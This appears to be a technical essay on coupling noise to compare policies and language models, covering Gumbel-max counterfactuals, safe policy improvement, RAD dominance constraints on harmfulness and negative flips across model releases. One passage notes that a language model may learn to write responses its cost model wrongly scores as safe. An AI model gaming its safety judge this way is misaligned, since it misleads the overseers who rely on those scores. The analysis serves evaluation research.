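*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) works through a toy example of an AI agent that acts in several steps. One step retrieves information, a later tool call follows it 90% of the time, and two other steps do nothing. If we redo one step and let all later steps draw fresh noise, a useless step before the retrieval appears to matter exactly as much as the retrieval, because the retrieval gets redrawn too. If the later steps reuse their original noise, the useless step correctly has an effect of zero. But in about one run in ten the retrieval also has an effect of zero, because its direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel. A replay that comes out the same is therefore weak evidence that a step had no influence.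 Mahale adds that on a real server, a model's output can depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch, so fixing the seed may not reproduce the output.

### Sharing noise between two choices

Even with the events lined up, we need a rule that turns one piece of noise into a choice under two different sets of probabilities. The *Gumbel-max* construction is a popular one. For each option $i$, draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, set $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and choose the option with the largest value of

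$$\log p_i + g_i.$$

Option $i$ is chosen with probability exactly $p_i$. Using the same $g_i$ with the other policy's probabilities $p'_i$ couples the two policies.

Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed this coupling for reinforcement learning in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* because of a property they named *counterfactual stability*. Suppose option $i$ was chosen under the old probabilities, so $\log p_i + g_i \ge \log p_j + g_j$ for any other option $j$. Moving to the new probabilities adds $\log(p'_i/p_i)$ to the left side and $\log(p'_j/p_j)$ to the right. If $p'_i/p_i \ge p'_j/p_j$, the inequality still holds. The choice can therefore switch only to an option whose probability rose by a larger factor than $i$'s, or fell by a smaller one.

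Other rules fit the same data. One divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per option, each as long as that option's probability, then draws a single number and chooses the option whose segment contains it. The order of the segments is arbitrary. Oberst and Sontag's example has four options, with old probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 and new ones 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the old policy chose option 2, what would the new one have chosen on the same noise?

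| Rule for using the noise | The new policy's choice |
|---|---|
| Segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Always option 3 |
| Segments in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Always option 4 |
| Gumbel-max | Option 2 in 77% of cases, option 4 in 23% |

All three rules reproduce both lists of probabilities exactly, so no amount of data from the two policies could distinguish between them. The top row is strange because option 3 became less likely while option 2 stayed the same, and counterfactual stability rules it out. But ruling it out is a judgement about which mechanisms are sensible, and Oberst and Sontag say that data can't test it.

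### Patients who would have lived

They applied the construction mainly to medicine, using a small simulator they built of intensive care for sepsis, with four vital signs and three treatments. A patient goes home when all four signs are normal and treatment has stopped, which gives a reward of +1, and dies when at least three signs are out of range, which gives a reward of −1. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes blood glucose fluctuate more. The simulated physicians followed a policy computed with full knowledge of the disease, except that they acted at random 5% of the time.

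Oberst and Sontag fitted a model of the disease to the records of 1,000 patients, deliberately leaving out glucose and diabetes, and trained a new policy on the model. Two standard methods for estimating a policy's value from old records gave the new policy a higher value than the physicians' policy, but it did worse than the physicians' policy in the full simulator.

They then replayed each patient five times. For each replay, they sampled Gumbel noise compatible with what had happened to the patient and ran the new policy on that noise in the fitted model. About 10% of patients had died but survived in most of their replays. The chart of one such patient showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The fitted model did not include glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge.

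The replays were wrong about who would have lived, but they gave a doctor a useful list of charts to read. Their average was no more reliable than the earlier estimates. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging the replays over all patients gives the new policy's expected return in the model under any rule that reproduces the model's probabilities. Changing the rule only changes which patients appear to gain and which appear to lose.

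Later work tries to rely less on a single rule. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) looks for the range of answers across many compatible mechanisms. Without further assumptions, this range is often too wide to be useful and widens over several steps, so the method adds two assumptions to narrow it. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. Judging by the sepsis example, these errors can do at least as much damage as the wrong coupling.

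### Two language models on the same noise

A language model writes by repeatedly sampling a *token*, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so Gumbel-max applies directly. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same prompt and the same Gumbel noise at each token position. Sharing the noise leaves each model's distribution of answers unchanged, and two identical models would always give identical answers. The models must share a token vocabulary, and the evaluator needs access to their token probabilities.

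They used three Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three compressed versions of the largest. They found similar results for models from the Mistral and Qwen families. They ran each of the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU with ten seeds. On college computer science, they needed 40% fewer samples with shared noise to estimate the difference in accuracy between the 1B and 3B models to within about 0.034. The saving reached 75% for very similar models. There was almost no correlation between very different models, and so almost no saving.

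Given enough samples, sharing noise between models doesn't change the differences in their accuracy, but it does change their win rates. Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave the six models 500 questions that people had put to chatbots and had GPT-4o choose the better of each pair of answers, with ties allowed. With independent noise, the 8B model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first place, with average win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With shared noise, the win rates were 0.367 and 0.356, and the uncompressed model alone ranked first. Sharing noise also increased ties between these two models by 24%.

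Their small example shows how a model can move from last place to first. Three models answer two prompts. Each prompt has two possible answers, one of which is preferred. The table gives each model's probability of producing the preferred answer and its average win rate against the other two models.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Win rate, independent noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
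| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Ranked by win rate, the models come out in the order C, B, A with independent noise and A, C, B with shared noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may be an effect of randomness. In this example, the order under shared noise matches the order by average quality, since A gives the preferred answer 70% of the time, C 69.5% and B 69%. The two win-rate orders differ because win rates don't count how often each model loses. Ranking by wins minus losses would have given A, C, B under either kind of noise.

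Sharing noise token by token has a weakness in longer texts, because once two answers differ by a word, the same noise acts on different sentences. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) objects that the method always raises the probability of the original token in the replay, even where the changed context gives that token a different meaning. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) nevertheless combines Gumbel-max for an agent's actions with a model of the environment to estimate what the agent would have reported if the user had worded the request differently.

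Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, couple whole responses instead. They draw a response $x$ from the old model, and the updated model keeps it with probability

$$\min\{1,\; p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)\}.$$

Otherwise they draw a replacement from the responses that the update made more likely, in proportion to the increase. This reproduces the updated model's distribution exactly and makes the two models agree as often as any coupling allows. They do this to save money on grading, since identical responses get identical scores, which cancel out of the difference. In two sets of experiments, this cancellation removed 55.8% and 90.1% of the responses that still needed grading after duplicates were removed.

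The cancellation can also hide losses. Suppose the old model writes A and the new model writes B on one draw, and they swap on the next. The average difference is zero whatever the grades are, so the method doesn't need to grade either response. But unless A and B are equally good, one draw was a gain and the other a loss. Zhang and colleagues point out that estimating the variance as well as the mean requires both grades again.

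### What improvement guarantees cover

Reinforcement learning has its own promises about beating a baseline, and the oldest is the *policy improvement theorem*. Write $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the expected return from situation $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards. If

$$Q^{\pi}(s, \pi'(s)) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \ \text{ for every } s, \quad \text{then} \quad V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \ \text{ for every } s.$$

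The proof starts from the fact that following $\pi'$ for one step and then returning to $\pi$ is at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout. The same is true from whatever state that step leads to, so following $\pi'$ for two steps is at least as good as following it for one, and so on for any number of steps.

"Every state" here is easy to confuse with statewise dominance. A state in reinforcement learning is the situation in which the policy acts, and chance can still affect the return, whereas a state of the world in decision theory settles every chance outcome. Suppose that in a single decision the baseline's action always returns 1, and another action returns 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The new action has the higher expected return, 1.2, so it counts as an improvement under the theorem. But it does worse than the baseline in 40% of episodes under any coupling,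 because the baseline's return never varies. The new policy also lacks first-order dominance over the baseline.

The theorem assumes that we know the expected returns. Methods for safe policy improvement estimate them from records of the baseline. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) allows performance to fall by up to a set amount. One well-known algorithm, SPIBB, departs from the baseline only where the records contain enough examples. It keeps the baseline's action probabilities everywhere else, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes. Because SPIBB copies the probabilities but not the random draws, two runs can still take different actions where the policies are identical.

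Other methods limit what a system may lose while it learns. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the constraint as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r(a_i) \ge (1 - \alpha)\, t\, r(a_b) \ \text{ for every } t,$$

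where $r(a_i)$ is the expected reward of the action in round $i$, $a_b$ is the baseline's action and $\alpha$ is the fraction that the company is willing to lose. Let the baseline earn 1 per round and let $\alpha$ be 0.1. After 50 rounds of the baseline's action, the learner can afford five rounds in a row with an expected reward of zero, because 50 is still more than 0.9 times 55. If each round is a different customer, those five customers pay for the experiment.

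*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) closes that gap by requiring the policy in *every* episode to be not much worse than the baseline, so earlier successes don't build up a budget. But the requirement still applies only to the episode's expected reward. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) states that its cumulative constraint applies to mean rewards, not to every sequence of rewards that could occur.

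### From 50% to 70%

Suppose the baseline succeeds in 50% of runs and the new policy in 70%, from the same start. For a yes-or-no outcome, this improvement is also first-order dominance. If the two policies draw their noise independently, the baseline succeeds and the new policy fails in $0.5 \times 0.3$, or 15%, of paired runs, and the reverse happens in $0.5 \times 0.7$, or 35%. If the noise acts on both policies in the same direction, as Gumbel-max noise does when there are only two options, no run changes from success to failure and 20% change from failure to success. Under other couplings, up to 30% of runs can change from success to failure.

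The meaning of the 15% depends on where the noise comes from. In two independent runs of the baseline, the first would succeed and the second fail 25% of the time, and nobody would call that harm. If the noise comes only from the model's sampler, a user of the new model has a 70% chance of success however we couple that run to a baseline run that never took place. But if the noise is something that would have been there anyway, such as the user's illness or the traffic on a road, there may be a fact about who would have succeeded under the baseline, and choosing a convenient coupling doesn't change it.

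Copying the baseline can remove the losses. Under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, if the only two possible responses are a right one and a wrong one, the new model keeps all of the baseline's right responses and replaces two fifths of its wrong ones, which gives 70% success with no losses. This depends on the models having responses in common. If the new model words everything differently, every replacement is an independent draw and the losses return to 15%. A developer who can check the result before the user relies on it, for example by running tests on code, can do better by running the baseline first and calling the new policy only when the baseline fails. With independent noise, that combination succeeds 85% of the time and never loses a case that the baseline would have won. It takes extra computation, and many tasks have no such check.

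The alternative is noise that affects both policies in the same direction, so that any luck good enough for the baseline is also good enough for the new policy. With one step, the rank matching from the proof of Strassen's theorem does this. With many steps, being better at each step doesn't guarantee a better outcome, because an early success can lead to a worse situation. Klein and colleagues simulated an HIV prevention programme in which men and women form changing partnerships. When all the draws came from one sequence, continuing the programme appeared to cause extra infections in a significant number of runs. Lining up the draws removed nearly all of these cases. The few that remained weren't errors, because preventing an early infection changes later events and occasionally leads to more people being infected.

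## A language model trained to dominate its reference in harmfulness

Dominance can be a training target as well as a test. Chittepu and colleagues propose Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which trains a language model so that its distribution of harmfulness improves on that of a reference model. RAD's constraint doesn't require the trained model to dominate the reference, since a model can satisfy it even if the more harmful half of its responses becomes even more harmful. Most readers would assume otherwise from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which describes RAD as imposing a "distributional dominance constraint".

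### Turning harm into a number

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model* to predict which response people prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harmfulness.

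The cost model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $c(x, y)$, and a higher number means more harm. Its numbers should reproduce people's comparisons through the formula

$$P(y \text{ is judged more harmful than } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c(x,y) - c(x,y'))}}.$$

The formula depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 100 to every cost for one prompt wouldn't change its predictions. This means we can't use comparisons alone to find where safe responses end and unsafe ones begin, or whether a response to one prompt is more harmful than a response to another. Safe RLHF therefore also collects a label, safe or unsafe, for each response, and imagines a response exactly on the boundary, with a cost of 0. The chance that people label $y$ unsafe is then $1/(1 + e^{-c(x,y)})$, which is 50% at a cost of 0 and 99.3% at a cost of 5. A response counts as safe if its cost is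 0 or less.

Safe RLHF then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its *average* cost below a limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this method's weakness "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost didn't make it any safer.

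### A constraint that counts only improvements

RAD uses the whole distribution of costs. Each model's distribution comes from repeatedly drawing a prompt at random and recording the cost of the model's response, so it pools all prompts and responses. The quantiles are $Q_{\text{new}}(q)$ for the new model and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for the reference. Because lower costs are better, the new model is better if its quantiles are never higher than the reference's and some are lower. Chittepu and colleagues write this relation as the *reference's* costs dominating the new model's, because the reference's costs are larger.

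The quantity that RAD controls is

$$L = \int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+ \, dq,$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Training maximises reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the reference model, subject to $L \ge \kappa$. Chittepu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10.

The integral adds up the quantile gaps where the new model is better and ignores the gaps where it is worse. Suppose each model produces four costs with equal probability:

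| Part of the distribution | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cost | −20 | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| New cost | −50 | −40 | 15 | 25 |
| Contribution to the integral, before averaging | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The cost is 30 lower over half the quantiles and 5 higher over the other half. The integral is 15, which is above 10, so the new model passes. But it still gives unsafe responses half the time, and those responses are now more harmful. Only responses that were already safe improved. At a cost of −10, the formula above already gives about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unsafe label.

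The model in the table would also pass Safe RLHF's test with a limit of −10, because its average cost is −12.5. The average of the positive gaps can't be smaller than the average of all the gaps, which is the fall in average cost, so any model that lowers the average cost by 10 has $L \ge 10$. In the experiments, the reference's average cost was about 0, and Chittepu and colleagues set Safe RLHF's limit at −10 to make the comparison fair. Any model that met this limit would therefore also have met RAD's basic constraint.

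The converse is false. If the new costs were −40, −30, 40 and 50, the integral would be exactly 10, which is enough to satisfy RAD's basic constraint, but the average cost would rise from 0 to 5. Taken literally, that constraint is looser than the limit on average cost that it replaces.

### The missing half

To require dominance, one would also have to control the gaps in the other direction:

$$R = \int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{new}}(q) - Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big)_+ \, dq.$$

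Chittepu and colleagues call these reverse violations. The new model is at least as good at every quantile exactly when $R$ is 0, and in the table $R$ is 2.5. They prove that the average cost falls by $L - R$, here $15 - 2.5 = 12.5$. They also state that a model that meets the constraint is guaranteed to lower the average cost by $\kappa$ *if* the reverse violations vanish. Otherwise the guaranteed reduction is only $\kappa - R$, so no reduction is guaranteed once $R$ is as large as $\kappa$.

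They add that reverse violations typically approach zero near the end of training. This is plausible. Leaving aside a smoothing step, each response earns a bonus for every quantile level at which the new model beats the reference and the new model's cost is at least as high as the response's own. In the table, a response with a cost of −50 earns the bonus at both levels where the new model wins, one with a cost of −40 earns it at one level, and the two unsafe responses earn nothing. Training therefore favours safe responses over unsafe ones, which should shrink the harmful half over time. But a response with a cost of 15 and one with a cost of 25 both get no bonus, so if the second is more helpful, the reward model will favour it.

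A visible improvement in a plot of costs doesn't establish whether $R$ is zero either. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset that RAD uses, shows costs shifting downwards after ordinary Safe RLHF training. Costs can shift this way even if a small part of the distribution gets worse, and in safety work the harmful end may be the part we care about.

Other methods measure the worst gap instead of adding up the good ones. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) takes the largest difference between the two cumulative distribution functions in the unfavourable direction. *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses the worst dominance gap between a candidate policy and the current one. In the table, the reference has a 75% chance of a cost of 10 or less and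 the new model has only a 50% chance, so the worst gap is 25 percentage points and the new model fails. If there is no such gap at any threshold, the new model is at least as good throughout the distribution.

### Matched quantiles and unmatched prompts

RAD computes $L$ with *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible when each move has a price. Here the price of pairing a reference cost with a new cost is the amount by which the new one is lower, or zero if it isn't lower. A theorem that Chittepu and colleagues take from *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) gives

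$$L = \min_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\big[(C_{\text{ref}} - C_{\text{new}})_+\big],$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ and $C_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' costs and the minimum is over every way of pairing them. Matching quantiles attains the minimum.

So the constraint does guarantee that, across individual cases, the average gain, with losses counted as zero, is at least $\kappa$, whatever the true pairing is. It doesn't limit the average loss. Pairings with a larger average gain also have a larger average loss, as in the ten-episode example.

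Chittepu and colleagues can use the formula to train the model. They add a smoothing term and solve the transport problem with a fast procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm, which shows how $L$ would respond to a small change in each quantile. But this calculation pairs quantiles by sorting costs, so it matches the new model's 30th percentile with the reference's 30th percentile. The responses at those two positions will usually answer different prompts.

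This matters even when the dominance is genuine. Suppose two prompts are equally common, one about picking locks and one about medicine doses, and each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The reference's answers have a cost of 5 on the lock prompt and −5 on the dose prompt. The new model's answers have a cost of −6 on the lock prompt and 4 on the dose prompt. Sorted, the costs are −5 and 5 for the reference and −6 and 4 for the new model, so the new model is better by 1 at every quantile, and $R$ is 0. Yet anyone who asks about doses now gets an unsafe answer where the reference gave a safe one. Changing the random seed would not help, because both models are deterministic.

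Peng and colleagues avoid this kind of compensation by requiring *every* response to have a cost of 0 or less. Their training method, RePO, penalises the average of $(c(x,y))_+$, the amount by which a response's cost exceeds 0. The dose answer adds 4 to the penalty before averaging, however harmless the lock answer becomes. They say that finding a model that fully meets this requirement is very hard, perhaps impossible, so RePO only gets closer to it. The requirement also doesn't compare responses with the reference, so an answer whose cost rises from −12 to −1 still meets it.

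### What happened in the experiments

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with about 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions and used the result as the reference. They fitted the reward and cost models to the comparisons in the BeaverTails dataset, then trained further versions with Safe RLHF and with RAD, using three random seeds for each.

They tried seven versions of RAD, which weight the quantiles differently. With a weight $w(q)$ inside the integral, the constraint becomes

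$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+ \, dq \ge \kappa.$$

The uniform variant weights every quantile equally, which gives the basic constraint above. The CVaR variant, named after the financial measure conditional value at risk, puts all the weight on the most harmful tenth of responses. The new model in the earlier table would fail the CVaR constraint, since the cost of its worst tenth is 5 higher than the reference's and the integral would be 0. But this variant ignores the other nine tenths of the distribution, so it doesn't enforce dominance either.

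In the first of two tests, the trained cost model judged responses to the BeaverTails test prompts. In the second, GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of responses to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests for harmful content that was not used in training. The table gives averages over the three seeds.

| Model | Safe responses, BeaverTails | Less harmful than the reference, HarmBench | Tie | More harmful than the reference |
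|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | | | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 68.1% | 20.4% | 11.5% |
| RAD, uniform | 92% | 67.1% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 72.9% | 15.7% | 11.4% |

All the trained models improved greatly on the reference, but the uniform variant was no safer than Safe RLHF on the first test and lost to the reference about twice as often on the second. This is less surprising given that its constraint is the looser of the two. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD models give a higher proportion of safe responses than both baselines. Five of the seven variants did, with 94% to 97% of their responses safe. The exceptions were the uniform variant and one that concentrates on a single quantile, which averaged 88% and varied a lot between seeds.

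Cen and colleagues also report a "dominance difference" between each pair of models, which is $L - R$ under a chosen weighting. Without weights, this is the difference in average cost. A positive value doesn't establish dominance, because $L - R$ can be positive when neither term is zero, as with 15 and 2.5. But if the sign changes with the weighting, neither model dominates the other, because a dominant model would be at least as good under both weightings. For example, the CVaR variant had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower average over the worst tenth, so neither dominates. They describe this as a general difficulty with using dominance as a goal, since it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

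The HarmBench figures are the only ones in the table that compare responses to the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the uniform variant's response more harmful than the reference's on about a quarter of the prompts. Some of these losses may be due to chance, since either model could have answered the same prompt differently. They may also be small, because the judge was asked which response was less harmful, and a response can lose without being unsafe.

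### What a 97% safety rate rules out

The yes-or-no bound from the ten-episode example gives a firmer limit on one kind of loss. A case is a *new failure* if the reference's response was safe and the new model's is unsafe. If 97% of the new model's responses are safe, then at most 3% of cases can be new failures under any coupling, because each new failure involves an unsafe response from the new model. For the uniform variant, the bound is 8%, averaged over three training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the bound for a particular trained model could be noticeably higher.

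The improvement from 55% to 97% also means that between 42% and 45% of all cases went from unsafe to safe. The figure is 42% if no safe case became unsafe, and 45% if the 3% of cases that are unsafe at the end are all new failures. Changes from unsafe to safe are therefore at least fifteen times as common as new failures.

The choice of baseline matters more when the safety rates are close. If a developer replaced Safe RLHF's model (93% safe) with the uniform variant (92% safe), between 1% and 8% of cases would be new failures. With the CVaR variant instead, new failures would still be at most 3% of cases, but the net gain would fall to 4%.

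The cap depends on the accuracy of the judge, which here is the same cost model that the language model was trained to satisfy. The language model may learn to write responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Peng and colleagues' results suggest how much the cost model could overrate safety. They tested a model that others had trained from Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF, and the cost model rated 90.6% of its responses safe. GPT-4 rated only 51.2% safe, though mostly on different prompts, so the change of judge accounts for only part of the difference. For RePO the two figures were 96.1% and 72.0%. By GPT-4's ratings, the Safe RLHF model fails nearly 49% of the time, but the original model was safe only 23.7% of the time. New failures can occur only where the original model was safe, so the cap is 23.7% instead of the 9.4% implied by the cost model's ratings.

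Cost models can also err in the other direction. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example of a safe response that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe. Such errors make the cap too high, which is the less dangerous mistake. RAD's own models were judged independently on HarmBench, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared responses with each other and didn't give a safety rate to which the bound could apply.

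Even with a perfect judge, the 3% is a share of responses, not of users. If each user gets ten responses, up to 30% of users could have one new failure. The failures could also all fall on one topic. If questions about medicine doses made up 3% of all prompts, every one of them could go from safe to unsafe without exceeding the cap. The cap for each group of prompts is the failure rate within that group, and those rates can differ a lot. The uniform variant's responses were safe 95% of the time when the reward model scored them as more helpful than the reference's, but only about 65% of the time when it scored them as less helpful.

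The cap also depends on where we draw the line between safe and unsafe. Suppose 97% of a new model's responses are safe, but nearly all of those have moved from a cost of −12 to a cost of −1. None of them is a new failure, because they were safe before too, but each is more harmful than the response it replaced. If we draw the line lower, at −5 for example, the same argument caps the share of cases that cross it at the share of new responses that cost more than −5. Here that is nearly all of them, so the cap rules out almost nothing.

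A low failure rate also doesn't limit how bad the failures are. The 3% might be mildly rude replies or detailed instructions for making a weapon. Genuine dominance would make costs above *any* threshold no more common than under the reference, including the thresholds that mark the worst harm. RAD's constraint can't guarantee this because it doesn't control reverse violations. In the four-cost example, the reference never produced a response with a cost above 20, but the new model does so a quarter of the time.

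## Answers that get worse when a language model is updated

A *negative flip* is an input that the old model handled correctly and the new model gets wrong. For example, a safe response may become unsafe after training, but negative flips also happen on ordinary tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. A *positive flip* is a wrong answer that becomes right. The accuracy gain is the share of all inputs that are positive flips minus the share that are negative flips. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a new model with higher accuracy has first-order dominance over the old one, even if there are negative flips on individual inputs.

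The term "negative flip" comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a "new and improved" photo program that makes mistakes on old photos that the previous version got right. It defines the *negative flip rate* as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of test inputs. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides by the number of inputs that the old model got right.

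The flip rate depends heavily on the denominator. For one update, Sheng and Lu count 365 flips among the 1,245 questions that the old model answered correctly, or 29.3%. Yan and colleagues' formula would divide by all 3,000 questions in the test, giving 12.2%. Someone who relies on answers that already work may care more about the 29.3%, but only the 12.2% can be subtracted from the share of positive flips to give the accuracy gain. Since accuracy rose by 2.1 points, positive flips must have been about 14.3% of all questions.

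### Training against flips

In 2024, researchers tried two methods of reducing flips during training, using models that are now old. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on good example responses, trained it further on human preferences, and compared the result with the starting model. In one example, the models were asked "What are the toughest questions in the world?" The starting model listed some, while the preference-trained model avoided a direct answer.

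Open-ended responses have no answer key, so the comparison used scores from a reward model and ignored differences of less than 0.1. One experiment used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The trained model's response scored higher than the starting model's on 61.6% of prompts and lower on 20.5%. Scoring higher three times as often as lower doesn't establish dominance, because a few of the drops in score could be very large.

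FlipGuard adds a penalty that applies only where the new model is doing worse. Let $R$ be the reward model's score, and let $y_{\text{old}}$ and $y_{\text{new}}$ be the two models' responses to a prompt $x$. If

$$R(x, y_{\text{old}}) - R(x, y_{\text{new}}) > \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, the method adds $-\gamma \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{old}} \mid x)$ to the quantity that training minimises. This term shrinks as the new model becomes more likely to write the old response, so training pulls the new model back towards the old one on that prompt. On other prompts the penalty is zero. The weight $\gamma$ was 0.01 here, small enough that the original training goal still dominated.

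With the penalty, flips fell from 20.5% to 18.1% and the win rate rose to 66.1%. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, flips fell from 24.1% to 20.5%, but the win rate barely changed. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, flips fell only from 19.4% to 19.0%. Zhu and colleagues also tried pulling the model back on every prompt, whether or not it had got worse. This left 21.0% flips as measured by the reward model, slightly more than with no penalty.

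Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, looked at developers who adapt a base model to a task and have to repeat the work when a new base model comes out. Replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers were negative flips, meaning the old model got them right and the new one got them wrong. They then trained a small add-on for the new model to imitate the old model wherever the add-on predicted the wrong next token, and the new model elsewhere. This cut negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%, perhaps because the add-on combined what both models knew. It helped much less when the new model was already far better than the old one.

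They also tested summaries of conversations, scoring each by its overlap with a summary written by a person. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised the average score from 32.06 to 32.28, yet 49% of the summaries scored lower. The 49% includes every drop, however small, but this is still a real case of the pattern in the ten-episode example.

### Five updates on six tests

In August 2026, Sheng and Lu published a study of actual releases that compared five pairs of models, each pair from a single family: Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Llama 3 and 3.1, Mistral v0.2 and v0.3, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and Gemma 1.1 and 2. They treated a sixth pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, separately because the newer model was much stronger, by an average of 29 points.

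Their tests were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programs, checked by running them). They used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token, so none of the flips come from random sampling. They also left out answers that hit the length limit, so that running out of space would not count as a failure.

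Each cell below gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, then the number of negative flips out of the answers the old model got right.

| Test | Qwen2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | Qwen2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +2.1; 365 of 1,245 | −0.6; 277 of 951 | +1.8; 234 of 826 | +8.2; 274 of 999 | +14.2; 217 of 880 |
| GPQA | +4.5; 61 of 147 | +1.1; 40 of 136 | +1.3; 38 of 126 | +2.5; 61 of 136 | +7.6; 60 of 127 |
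| GSM8K | +3.1; 31 of 1,196 | +4.8; 85 of 1,047 | +12.7; 132 of 559 | +9.2; 45 of 1,075 | +35.6; 32 of 657 |
| MATH | +7.5; 180 of 3,437 | +23.6; 228 of 1,139 | +1.8; 248 of 449 | +19.6; 152 of 2,510 | +32.0; 115 of 650 |
| HumanEval | +1.2; 15 of 125 | +6.1; 17 of 86 | +13.0; 10 of 43 | +6.1; 12 of 115 | +18.3; 17 of 67 |
| MBPP | +2.8; 40 of 296 | +2.2; 26 of 257 | +9.4; 17 of 121 | +8.5; 29 of 248 | +15.0; 24 of 186 |

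Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and all 30 had negative flips. The flip rate ranged from 2.6% for Qwen3 on GSM8K to 55.2% for Mistral v0.3 on MATH. In the Mistral case, the new model missed more than half of the questions the old model had answered correctly, but its overall accuracy was still 1.8 points higher.

A large accuracy gain doesn't guarantee few flips either. Gemma 2 gained 14.2 points on MMLU-Pro but lost about a quarter of the answers that Gemma 1.1 had got right. Some of those lost answers may have been lucky guesses, because the models had to choose an option without working through the problem first. On GPQA, where accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, lucky guesses probably explain much of the very high flip rates.

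Other flips are plainly new mistakes. One GSM8K problem describes a teacher who gives five dance classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly counted 33 classes and got $7,425. Qwen3 did the arithmetic correctly but misread the problem as one class per weekday, so it counted 13 classes and got $2,925.

### Predicting a flip and going back to the old model

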